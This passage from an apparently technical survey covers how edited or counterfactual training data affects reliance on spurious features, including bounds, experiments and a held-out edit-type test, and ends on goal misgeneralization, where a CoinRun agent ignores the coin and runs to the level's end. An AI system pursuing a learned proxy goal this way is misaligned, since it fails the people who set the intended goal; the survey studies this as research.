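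A classifier that uses such a combination has a lower training error than one that uses only robust features, so invariant risk minimization selects it over the robust one. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that with $E \le d_e$ and strong enough proxies, a classifier that uses only proxies can satisfy the method's conditions and have a lower training error than the robust one. They expect real problems to have far more proxy dimensions than environments.

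If the mixture isn't linear, counting dimensions no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that matches the ideal one on almost all the training data but behaves like an ordinarily trained one in any environment far enough from the training environments. Ruling it out would require training environments that roughly cover the range in which the classifier will be used.

### When logarithmically many are enough

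The requirement of more than $d_e$ environments is specific to one method and one model of the data. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) changes both and needs only on the order of $\log d_e$ environments. It keeps the linear mixture and the unlimited examples, and assumes that robust features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. It adds the assumption that each environment has its own random pattern of correlations among the proxies. Formally, the proxies' covariance matrix in each environment is an arbitrary bounded matrix plus $GG^\top$, where the entries of $G$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

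This gives the learner much more information per environment. The algorithm takes a small group of environments and finds the largest set of feature directions whose variances and correlations, given the label, match across the group. It discards the other directions and repeats the search with a new group. Each round removes about half or more of the remaining proxy directions, so doubling the number of proxies adds roughly one round.

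Ordinary training and invariant risk minimization can still fail in this model with $d_e$ environments or fewer, so the reduction in environments needed comes from the algorithm as well as the added randomness. Chen and colleagues mention an even simpler algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but they call it extremely brittle because it relies on the exact form of the data model. They also describe their assumptions as fairly special. On handwritten digits with a row of added noise, the discarding stage alone would not have found features informative about the digit, so they tested adapted versions instead.

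The assumption about robust features is also restrictive. The habitat behind an animal in a camera-trap picture differs between cameras even for the same species, so an algorithm that keeps only features that match across cameras would probably discard the habitat.

### Lowering the number of dimensions

Gao and colleagues allow for features like habitat and study average performance, whereas the results above concern the worst case. In their linear model, each environment has hidden attributes, some robust (the habitat) and some spurious (the scenery in front of one camera). The $D$ training environments have unlimited examples each and come from the same distribution as the test environments. The features that differ between environments have $p_{\text{dom}}$ dimensions, of which $p_{\text{robust}}$ are robust.

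With few cameras, chance links between scenery and habitat let a model infer one from the other. Gao and colleagues measure the harm as extra error compared with the best possible model. A useful unit is the extra error of a model that ignores everything that differs between environments, which is

$$B = \frac{\tau^2 \gamma^2 \lVert \beta_{\text{robust}} \rVert^2}{1 + \gamma^2}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the attributes between environments, $\gamma^2$ is that variance divided by the variance within an environment, and $\beta_{\text{robust}}$ is the effect of the robust attributes on the quantity to predict.

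Their Theorem 1 covers training without edits. If $D < p_{\text{dom}}$, the problem is underspecified, because there are fewer environments than dimensions to learn about, and the expected extra error is at least

$$B\left(1 - \frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right).$$

Theorem 2 covers targeted edits, which randomize the scenery and keep the habitat. The dimension that matters falls from $p_{\text{dom}}$ to $p_{\text{robust}}$. If $\gamma^2 > 1$ and $D > 2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\ln(4Dp_{\text{robust}})/(1-r)^2$ for some $r$ between 0 and 1, the expected extra error is at most

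$$B\left(\frac{1}{D} + \frac{2\,(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\ln(4Dp_{\text{robust}})}{D\,(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right).$$

Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 5 robust dimensions, 500 spurious ones and $\gamma^2 = 10$. With these values and 200 environments, the formulas give an extra error of at least 60% of $B$ without edits and at most about 6% of $B$ with them.

Theorem 3 guarantees that targeted edits help on average if the number of robust dimensions is small compared with the total and $D$ lies in a certain range, which is 240 to 311 environments in this example. The range is conservative, since the two bounds already separate at 200 and the simulations also showed a large gap outside it.

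The model still has to learn the five habitat dimensions from real cameras. An editor who knows that scenery is irrelevant can remove the need for hundreds of environments, but the edits contain no new information about which animals live where.

### One edited environment in place of many

For the same reason, an editor doesn't need $d_e + 1$ environments in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Within one environment, the best classifier gives the proxies the weights $2\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$. If an editor sets every proxy independently of the label, the proxy averages no longer depend on the label, so $\mu_e = 0$ and these weights are zero. Ordinary training on this one environment then gives the classifier that invariant risk minimization needs more than $d_e$ real environments to find.

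This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes linearly independent averages and so excludes an environment whose averages are all zero. Real environments would almost never have all-zero averages, but an editor can aim for them. The argument still assumes unlimited examples and an editor who changes every proxy. In practice, the number of edits needed depends on whether training uses the pairs or only the edited examples.

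### Counting with pairs

A linear predictor gives an example $x$ the score $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is its list of weights. If $x'$ is a label-preserving edit of $x$ and both should get the same score, then

$$w \cdot (x' - x) = 0.$$

Each pair therefore removes one direction that $w$ can use. If the proxies span $k$ directions, removing them all takes at least $k$ pairs, and $k$ are enough if the pairs' differences are linearly independent and lie entirely within the proxy directions.

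In one example, a picture of a cow has the value 1 for each of three features: shape, grass and light. An editor can change the picture in several ways.

| Edit | Change in shape, grass, light | What it requires of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Replace grass with sand | 0, −2, 0 | $w_{\text{grass}} = 0$ |
| Darken the scene | 0, 0, −2 | $w_{\text{light}} = 0$ |
| Paste the cow onto a dark beach | 0, −2, −2 | $w_{\text{grass}} + w_{\text{light}} = 0$ |
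| Replace grass with sand and blur the cow | −1, −2, 0 | $w_{\text{shape}} + 2w_{\text{grass}} = 0$ |

The first two edits together remove both proxies. The dark beach edit changes both at once, so it requires only that their weights cancel. A predictor with weights of 1 on shape, 0.5 on grass and −0.5 on brightness meets this condition, yet it gives a cow on *bright* sand a score of 0, which favors neither class. Making the same edit to a thousand cows would add nothing, because every pair gives the same equation. The blurred cow is worse, because it forces a predictor that uses shape to also use grass in the opposite direction.

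Real edits often change several features at once. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a system for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, gives an example from natural language inference. The shortcut is a contrast between extreme words, such as "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis, and its presence makes the odds of a contradiction about ten times higher. The system rewrote one sentence pair so that this shortcut and three others disappeared, while the sentences still contradicted each other. This is a good edit, but for a linear predictor it gives only one equation for four weights. Determining all four would require other edits that change the features in different combinations.

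An editor can also cover only half of a single named feature. In Mouli and colleagues' product-review example, tone can be positive, negative or neutral, so removing it takes two independent differences. An editor who always assumes the reviewer is straightforward produces only one of these, the difference between positive and negative.

Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025) develop this argument into a theory in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*. They assume a linear model in which only proxies change between environments, and prove that the error in a new environment is bounded by the training error plus a term for the proxy directions that the pairs fail to remove. If the edits are error-free, that term is zero once there are as many independent pairs as proxy dimensions. In a simulation with 20 proxy dimensions, 20 error-free pairs were enough to match the accuracy of a model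 trained on the test environment.

When pairs are imperfect, each one has a slightly wrong difference, so a strict rule that no prediction may change within any pair removes a new direction for every pair. Once there are more pairs than proxy dimensions, the rule also removes robust features. Bai and colleagues instead find the few directions in which the differences are largest overall and remove only those. Removing too few leaves some proxies in use, and removing too many lowers accuracy even on familiar data. In the simulation with 100 slightly noisy pairs, accuracy peaked when they removed about 20 directions. With much noisier pairs, accuracy was lower and peaked when they removed slightly more.

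They also tested the method on real images, training only a linear layer on top of the image model CLIP. In the coloured digits, the link between colour and label reversed at test time. The Waterbirds score is for the combination of bird and background where the model did worst.

| Pairs used in training | Coloured digits | Waterbirds, worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 78.1% |
| Random images | 17.6% | 26.9% |
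| Most similar images | 64.9% | 52.1% |
| Approximate counterfactual pairs | 69.3% | 81.2% |

A model trained on the digits' test environment scored 73.0%, so the counterfactual pairs recovered nearly all of the loss. The pairs added only 3.1 points on Waterbirds, and average accuracy there fell from 88.5% to 86.4%. Random pairs did very badly on Waterbirds because two arbitrary images also differ in the bird, so the quality of the differences mattered far more than simply having pairs.

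Label-flipping edits leave the proxies unchanged, so the proxies cancel out when the two versions are compared, however many there are. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) proves a result of this type for models that score answers, using edits that reverse one randomly chosen robust attribute of an answer. Under the paper's assumptions, the error of a regression that favours few non-zero weights has a bound that grows with the number of robust attributes but not with the number of proxies. The bound doesn't by itself give the number of edits needed. The result also depends on edits that reach all the robust attributes, because an attribute that the editors never change looks like a proxy. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* analyses this problem with its own linear model.

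### Counting with random settings

Many developers simply train on edited examples without using the pairs. Suppose an editor has a list of $m$ two-valued features and sets each one by a coin toss in every edited example. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and the feature $z_j$ is also $+1$ or $-1$. Over $n$ edits, their correlation is the average

$$r_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i z_{ij}.$$

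The coin toss ignores the label, so each product $y_i z_{ij}$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and the average should be near zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such an average strays, gives

$$P(|r_j| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

The probability that at least one of the $m$ features strays this far is at most $m$ times as large. Setting $2m\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$ equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

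$$n = \frac{2\ln(2m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a feature agrees with the label in at most 55% of the edits, compared with an ideal of 50%. If $\delta = 0.05$, ten features need about 1,200 edits, a thousand need about 2,120, and a million need about 3,500. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of edits needed, which is a larger increase than going from ten features to a million.

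This count applies only to the edited examples. Including the originals would add their correlations to the data, so the editor has to either leave them out or add one copy of each with every named feature switched.

The editor also has to change all the features in the same example. Suppose there are ten proxies, each with a correlation of 0.8, and the editor makes ten copies of each original, switching a different proxy in each. Across the eleven versions, any given proxy has its old value ten times and its new value once, so its correlation falls only to about 0.65. For training on pairs, changing one feature at a time is better, because it produces the independent differences that this training needs. The editor should therefore know which kind of training will follow before starting.

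### Features in combination

A model can also use combinations of features, and mirroring doesn't remove all of them. If grass and light are each coded as +1 or −1, switching both leaves their product unchanged. Suppose cows in the original pictures usually appear on bright grass or dark sand, and camels on dark grass or bright sand. Neither the ground nor the light predicts the animal by itself, but the combination does, and it still does after every picture has a mirrored copy.

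Independent coin tosses do break such links, and the formula can include them if each product of two named features is added to the list. Ten features then become 55 items, and a thousand become 500,500. A model could also use a weighted sum of many features, each with a tiny accidental correlation to the label. With $m$ features and $n$ edits, the best-fitting weighted sum explains, on average, a share $m/n$ of the label's variance by chance. With a thousand features and 2,120 edits, that is 47%, even though no single feature has a correlation above 0.1.

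A single feature with a correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1% of the variance. The last column of the table gives the number of edits at which the best weighted sum also accounts for 1% on average. The other columns use $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Named features | Each feature alone | Products of two as well | Products of any number | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,200 | 1,540 | 2,120 | 1,000 |
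| 100 | 1,660 | 2,440 | 14,600 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 3,360 | 139,400 | 100,000 |

The differences hardly matter for ten features, but for a thousand the logarithmic count is far too low if the model can weight all of them freely. Accidental correlations are less of a danger when the model detects the robust features well, because they help only with what those features leave unexplained.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, find the same divide in a more general setting. Let the true rule depend on at most $k$ of $n$ features, and let the learner consider only rules that do the same. The number of training examples it needs for an error of at most $\epsilon$ then grows roughly as

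$$\frac{d + k \log n}{\epsilon},$$

where $d$ measures how complicated a rule on $k$ features can be. With high probability, every such rule that fits the training data also works in any new environment where the features used by that rule and by the true one are distributed as in training. All other features may change arbitrarily.

They extend the result to environments that overlap with training only on these features. If every combination of feature values that is reasonably common in the new environment is at least $r$ times as common in training, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of about $1/r$. Randomized edits provide this overlap. Two features set by independent coin tosses take each of their four combinations of values in a quarter of the edits, so $r$ is at least $1/4$ however the features are distributed in the new environment. With $q$ features, $r$ is at least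 $1/2^q$, so the number of examples needed depends heavily on how many features the rule uses together and only slightly on how many the editor named.

However, if the rule may depend on any weighted sum of the features, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $n$, and Aaronson and colleagues show that this is unavoidable for linear rules in general. Neural networks usually start by computing weighted sums of their inputs, so the logarithmic count is optimistic for them. These guarantees cover every rule that fits the data, though, and a trained network may happen to find a good rule with fewer examples.

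### Where more edits stop helping

Under these assumptions, the number of edits rarely limits coverage for lists of tens or a few hundred features. A usable human revision cost about $1.30 in 2019, so 1,200 edits would cost about $1,560 at that rate. The harder requirements are naming the features, changing them separately and keeping the labels correct.

It is sometimes unnecessary to name the features a model should ignore. Bai and colleagues point out that a laboratory can photograph the same specimens under two similar microscopes. If the differences between the microscopes are irrelevant to the task, the paired images show which directions to ignore without anyone having to describe them. Someone still needs to know that the differences are irrelevant. Bai and colleagues consider robustness likely infeasible without any prior knowledge, which fits the proof by Lin and colleagues that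 pooled data cannot identify the robust features.

An unnamed feature can do harm even if it has no correlation with the label. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The rule "answer correctly if the pixel is red, and the reverse otherwise" fits all of them. It would still fit after any number of edits to fur, lighting and background, but a single edit to the pixel would contradict it. A preference for rules that use few features would also exclude it.

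Changing features independently gets harder as their number grows. The formula treats randomizing a thousand features per example as no harder than randomizing ten, but a film review of a few hundred words can't hold a thousand independent changes. Many features also constrain one another. For example, if a review mentions a haunted house, only some adjectives will fit around it.

Label errors that depend on the feature don't average out. Suppose an editor randomly assigns genres to equal numbers of positive and negative film reviews, and a fifth of the positive reviews read as negative when rewritten as horror but keep their positive label. One in six of the horror reviews that read as negative is then labeled positive, compared with none of the romance reviews that read as negative. Genre has no correlation with the recorded label, yet the best classifier for this data uses genre, and more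 edits of the same kind would only make it learn this difference more precisely.

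## What happens to the features the edits leave out

No editor's list of features is complete. An editor may not notice a proxy, such as a watermark on a photograph, and label-preserving edits then leave it as predictive as before. The editor may also leave out robust features, because changing one decisive word can be enough to flip a label. Label-flipping edits can then train a model to ignore the robust features they don't change.

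### Robust features that look like proxies

Joshi and He illustrate the second problem in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. A premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. A worker can turn this entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every worker changes the verb, the same numbers appear with both labels, and a model can learn that numbers don't matter.

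They formalize this with the bell-curve model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The robust features $x_r$ have averages $y\,\mu_r$ and the proxies $x_s$ have averages $y\,\mu_s$, where $y$ is the label, and here every feature has a variance of 1. Least-squares regression on unlimited unedited data gives weight to both groups, because both predict the label in the same way. The robust predictor is

$$w_{\text{inv}} = \big[(I + \mu_r\mu_r^\top)^{-1}\mu_r,\ 0\big].$$

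A complete edit shifts the robust features by $-2y\mu_r$, which moves their mean to that of the opposite class, and leaves the proxies unchanged. The proxies are then uncorrelated with the label in the combined set of originals and edits. Regression on this set gives exactly $w_{\text{inv}}$, without the editor having to identify the proxies.

Suppose the edits change only some robust features, $x_{r1}$, and leave the others, $x_{r2}$, unchanged. Then $x_{r2}$ also loses its correlation with the label, and regression gives it a weight of zero, as it does the proxies.

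Proposition 1 states when this is worse than not editing at all. It assumes that all features have unit variance and that $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length 1, so the proxies are as informative in training as the robust features. At test time the proxies are unrelated to the label. A predictor's error is the average squared difference between its output and that of $w_{\text{inv}}$. Let $a = \lVert \mu_{r1} \rVert^2$ be the share of the robust signal that the edits change. According to the proposition, incomplete edits give a larger error than unedited data if

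$$a < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767.$$

This threshold is too high, because the proof omits a term. It treats edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated in the test data, although both follow the label and therefore correlate with each other. The published error for incomplete edits is $\frac12 + \frac{a}{1+a} - a$. With the missing term it becomes

$$\frac12 + \frac{a}{1+a} - \frac{2a}{1+a} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)},$$

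which equals the unedited model's error of 1/6 at $a = 0.5$. So in this model, edits do harm if they reach less than half of the robust signal, not less than three quarters.

For proxies of any strength $s = \lVert \mu_s \rVert^2$, the same algebra gives a threshold of $a = 1/(1+s)$. Edits need to reach only 20% of the robust signal if $s = 4$, but 80% if $s = 0.25$. Incomplete edits are therefore riskiest when the proxies are weak.

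In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) call the problem myopia. They measure the angle between a trained classifier and the robust one instead of the squared error. With unit variances, their formulas also give a threshold of $1/(1+s)$. They suggest that this explains why edits help more with sentiment, where a worker can change most of the features that matter, than with natural language inference, where there are many ways to flip a label.

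### Training on one type of edit and testing on others

Joshi and He tested this on the sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. They sorted the edits into six types: swapping a word, inserting words, deleting words, replacing a phrase, changing a number and changing a negation. Three types had enough examples to train on. Each training set had 700 original pairs and 700 edits of them, all of one type, and the comparison set had 1,400 unedited pairs. The model was RoBERTa, and the scores are averages over five runs.

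| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase changes | Number changes | Negations | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps only | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions only | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase changes only | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

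The largest loss is on negations, where training on insertions gave 55.0% and training on unedited data gave 69.3%. Training on phrase changes gave better results on other types of change, probably because replacing a phrase includes many of them.

Some of these losses depend on which pairs went into the training set. The negation test has only 80 examples, so 14 points is about 11 examples. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different training subsets, training on insertions still did worse on negations than training on unedited data (57.8% against 66.8%). But training on word swaps, which had done worse than unedited data on all five other types of edit, now did better on all five. The evidence that insertions do harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that training on one type of edit generally hurts performance on the others.

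The losses also nearly vanished when edits made up only 10% of 7,000 examples. A model trained on insertions then scored 77.3% on negations, the same as one trained on unedited data. This is expected, because with two labels an unedited feature would keep about 80% of its original correlation with the label. But a proxy would keep about 80% of its correlation too, so lowering the share of edits also reduces their benefit.

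On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, 683 edits in 9,427 training examples often improved accuracy on other types of edits. Adding word swaps raised accuracy on phrase changes from 69.0% to 80.8%. Adding negations slightly lowered accuracy on word swaps, from 65.8% to 63.2%.

### Why the gains fade

If missing types of edit are the problem, adding types should help even when the number of examples stays the same. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added one type at a time. Accuracy on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from other sources, rose with the number of types.

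Adding more edited examples helped less when they included no new types of edit. On MNLI, edited data did better than the same amount of unedited data below about 2,000 examples and worse above that. For the yes/no questions, adding more edited data lowered the score on a different dataset. Joshi and He explain that every new unedited example can bring a new robust feature, while workers keep making the same types of edit.

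A stronger pretrained model may already learn many of the omitted features from unedited data. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on edited data and 59.7% after training on unedited data, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) had reported a similar null result in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 unedited pairs, and on only the 1,700 originals behind the edits. On MNLI, the model trained with edits did no better than the one trained on the same number of unedited pairs, though it beat the one trained on the 1,700 originals. The set with edits contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set of the same size, because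 a minimal edit repeats most of its original. If editing a pair takes a worker as long as writing a new one, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

This is compatible with Kaushik and colleagues' finding that training on edited film reviews improved results on tweets and product reviews, since sentiment offers fewer ways to flip a label than more complicated tasks do. But similar gains can't be assumed for those tasks.

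### Edits that strengthen an existing proxy

Joshi and He counted the labels of hypotheses that contained a negation word, a well-known proxy for contradiction. Adding the edited pairs increased the share of these hypotheses labeled as contradictions, presumably because many editors had flipped labels by negating a statement.

They then tested on pairs in which a negation word appears without a contradiction. On a stress test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, accuracy was 57.5% after training on unedited data and 49.6% after training on edited data. On natural MNLI pairs with a misleading negation word, the figures were 63.3% and 55.7%. Huang and colleagues also found that training on edited data gave lower accuracy on the stress test, even compared with training on the much smaller set of originals.

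Word overlap is another known proxy, since hypotheses that repeat the premise's words tend to be entailments. The edits strengthened this link too, as might be expected when a minimal edit keeps most of a hypothesis's words. The effect on accuracy is hard to see because models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the test pairs where overlap is misleading.

### Proxies that label-preserving edits leave in place

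Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that removing one proxy can make a model do worse when another is misleading.

UrbanCars is a dataset of images made by pasting a car onto a background and adding a second object beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, so neither matches in only 0.25% of images. The table shows accuracy on images like those in training, and the drop in percentage points when the background, the object or both don't match the car.

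| Method | Accuracy as in training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Reweighting with background labels only | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Reweighting with object labels only | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Image edits (CF+F) | 96.8% | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

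Reweighting for one proxy more than doubled the loss from the other. The evidence that image edits have a similar effect is much weaker. CF+F removed the loss from the object, and the loss from the background grew by only 0.7 points. The test set has 500 images, according to the paper's supplement, so about 125 have only a misleading background, and 0.7 points is about one image.

On ImageNet, training with edits that changed texture reduced the model's reliance on texture but increased its bias towards the class "carton" when an image had a watermark. Adding a watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 points after ordinary training. The validation set has 50 images of cartons, so the difference is three images.

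Better evidence that edits can have this effect comes from Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*. This is a preprint by a single author, who discloses using AI assistants for the theory, proofs and experiments. In its linear model, each feature has a *salience* $s$, which in one version is the logarithm of the odds that the feature agrees with the label. Label-preserving edits randomize some of the proxies. The model classifies an example correctly if

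$$s_{\text{robust}} + \sum_{\text{unedited, agreeing}} s_j - \sum_{\text{unedited, misleading}} s_j > 0.$$

Suppose an animal's shape agrees with the label 88% of the time, the background 80% and a watermark 95%. The saliences are about 2.0, 1.4 and 2.9. On an image where only the watermark points to the wrong label, the total is $2.0 + 1.4 - 2.9 = 0.5$ and the model is right. After an editor randomizes the backgrounds, the total is $2.0 - 2.9 = -0.9$ and the model is wrong. The weight on the watermark hasn't changed, but the background no longer helps offset it.

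The worst case, in which background and watermark both mislead, still improves, with the total rising from $-2.3$ to $-0.9$. Alavi proves that in this model, editing another proxy never lowers accuracy on the worst combination of features, though it can lower accuracy on others. The model gets every combination right once the robust feature outweighs all unedited proxies together. In the example, randomizing only the watermark would be enough, since $2.0 - 1.4 = 0.6$, so it helps to edit the strongest proxies first. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, because both kinds of reweighting reduced the loss when both proxies misled.

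Real networks may also shift their reliance between proxies. In *MiMu* (2025), a model trained on images with both background and watermark proxies relied less on the background than a model trained on images with only the background proxy.

Alavi tested the theory on bird photographs with two proxies, a background and a watermark. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomizing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with background edits, 85.8% with watermark edits and 98.2% with both.

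A second test used pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial proxies, such as a coloured tint or a border. Editing four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures in which only the other four could mislead the network. Accuracy fell significantly for 11 of the 15 combinations of the unedited proxies and rose for none. The proxies were built to be separate and the animals were hard for the network to recognize, so the loss on natural images would probably be smaller.

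### More variety, better training and newer editors

The most direct response is to vary the edits more. Dixit and colleagues added retrieval to GPT-3 partly because Joshi and He had found that variety mattered, and Howard and colleagues allowed edits that change most of the sentence. Alavi tried 12 types of rewrite for natural language inference. Training on all 12 gave 64.7% on HANS, which tests for shortcuts such as word overlap. Training without edits gave 59.0%, and three methods that select among the types gave 62.3% to 62.8%. When it is unclear which proxies matter, using every available edit seems at least as good as choosing among them.

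A second response is to change the training objective. Fan and colleagues treat originals and edits as two environments and apply the penalty from invariant risk minimization. They also penalize differences between each original and its edit in the part of the representation that doesn't affect the prediction. This raised average accuracy on other datasets by 1.0 to 5.9 points. With human revisions, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.0% on sentiment and from 71.0% to 72.7% on natural language inference.

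The new objective helped most where the edits had lowered scores. RoBERTa scored 90.3% on other sentiment datasets after training on the unedited reviews alone. Training with one set of automatic edits lowered this to 81.6%, and the new objective raised it only to 87.5%.

Even in theory, comparing originals with label-flipped edits can't distinguish an unedited robust feature from a proxy, because both reverse their relation to the label between the two sets. Fan and colleagues show that a blend of the classifier for the originals and the classifier for the edits can be closer to the robust classifier than either, but this blend also restores some weight to proxies.

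In the error analysis, RoBERTa made more mistakes on sentences with complicated structure after training on edited reviews. One such sentence calls a film predictable and then praises its style. The model trained on originals correctly classified it as positive with 99% confidence, but the model trained on edited reviews narrowly misclassified it as negative. Workers mostly change words rather than sentence structure, so connectives like "but" stay the same in both versions.

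Li and colleagues propose the Last Layer Ensemble, shown in the table, to handle several known proxies. It trains a separate final layer on each kind of edit, plus a classifier that estimates which kind of change a new image shows and weights the layers accordingly. It did best overall on UrbanCars, but someone has to identify every proxy first.

Recent language models can easily produce many types of edit, but how people use them can narrow the variety again. *SALAD* (2025) has a language model change words in the parts of speech that matter most for accuracy. For natural language inference, it only turns entailments into contradictions and the reverse, so no edit shows what makes a pair neutral. In DISCO, an earlier system summarized in *COFFEQA* (2026), a second model trained on the task filters the generated edits. Such a filter may discard unusual edits that it can't classify, and these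 could be the most useful ones. Alavi similarly points out that if a checker tends to reject valid edits that change the model's prediction, the remaining problem looks smaller.

With images, the quality of the edits limited the results. Alavi's method uses language and vision models to guess the proxies from a classifier's mistakes and request edits that change them. On UrbanCars, it correctly identified the background and the second object as proxies. Accuracy on the worst combination was 20.0% without edits, 72.0% with generated edits and 94.1% with exact edits. On the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had changed the background.

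### Holding out one type of edit at a time

Someone with several types of edit can turn Joshi and He's experiment into a routine test. They can leave one type out of training, treat the feature it changes as one that nobody named, and measure how the model handles that feature.

For each type $k$, this takes three training runs with the same number of examples: one on all types, one on all types except $k$, and one on unedited data. All three models then take a test made of type-$k$ edits of examples that none of them saw in training. Let $A_k^{\text{all}}$, $A_k^{-k}$ and $A_k^{0}$ be their accuracies. Then

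$$\text{cost of omission} = A_k^{\text{all}} - A_k^{-k}, \qquad \text{transfer} = A_k^{-k} - A_k^{0}.$$

The omission gap is the performance a model loses because the edits leave out type $k$. Transfer measures how much the edits of other types help with type $k$, and a negative value means they made performance on it worse. Average transfer over all types estimates how the edits affect performance on a feature nobody named, and the lowest transfer gives a more cautious estimate.

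Joshi and He's results allow a rough version of this calculation. They trained on one type of edit and tested on the rest, which is harsher than leaving out only one type. The table averages their scores on word swaps, insertions and phrase changes.

| Training data | Unedited data | Type included in training | Type held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 examples, half of them edits, one subset | 75.6% | 78.1% | 72.0% |
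| The same, averaged over five subsets | 73.4% | 78.7% | 74.3% |
| 7,000 examples, 10% of them edits | 79.3% | 81.2% | 79.7% |

Transfer is −3.6 points in the first row but slightly positive in the other two. The edits gained 2 to 5 points on the types they covered and, on average, changed little on the types they didn't. A single training subset would have given the wrong impression, so the test needs several.

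The test set also needs enough examples. With 80 examples, an accuracy of 55% has a margin of error of about 11 points, compared with about 5 points for 400 examples. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) lists label-preserving rewrites that could be used. For MNLI, these include more or less word overlap, added negation, irrelevant context, different length, and a switch between active and passive voice. Closely related types of rewrite should be held out together, because training on phrase changes would make held-out word swaps look easy.

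With label-preserving edits, measuring how much the model's score changes is better than counting how often its predicted class changes. In Alavi's experiment with eight proxies, randomizing one of them rarely changed the predicted class, because the other seven together had more influence on it. A test that counted class changes found no proxies in three of five runs, while a test that measured score changes found all eight.

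Using performance on a held-out edit type to estimate transfer to unnamed features assumes that those features resemble the named ones. If an unnamed feature were a random draw from the same population as seven tested types, it would have a one in eight chance of showing worse transfer than all of them. But editors think of conspicuous features first, so the ones they miss aren't a random draw and could be weaker or stronger than the tested ones. If the same language model wrote all the edits, the trained model could also do well on the held-out type by recognizing patterns common to those edits, so the test should include some natural data.

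A good result therefore can't rule out a harmful proxy. Alavi derives a bound on a model's error on new data, including a correction for faulty edits, but it covers only the kinds of change that the edits make. The proof by Lin and colleagues implies that no test on the training data alone can extend the bound to other kinds of change.

Such a test can miss features like the watermark in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and Li and colleagues found that adding a similar watermark to the validation images lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, from 76.1% to 49.4%. Researchers had been editing textures and backgrounds in ImageNet for years by then, but holding out either one would not have revealed the network's reliance on the watermark.

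## Varying the goal and its proxies in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning agents can rely on unnoticed proxies, as the ImageNet classifiers did with the watermark. Such an agent chooses a series of actions in a game, a simulator or the physical world, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. If it relies on a proxy, it may use the skills it has learned to pursue the wrong goal.

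### The agent that ignored the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only points in the game, and ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

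This is goal misgeneralization, which differs from a failure of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck. To make the difference precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ through a level. Either the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$, or it is a "device" $d$ that follows a rule without a goal. With prior weights $\eta$ on the possible reward functions and devices, the path has the probabilities

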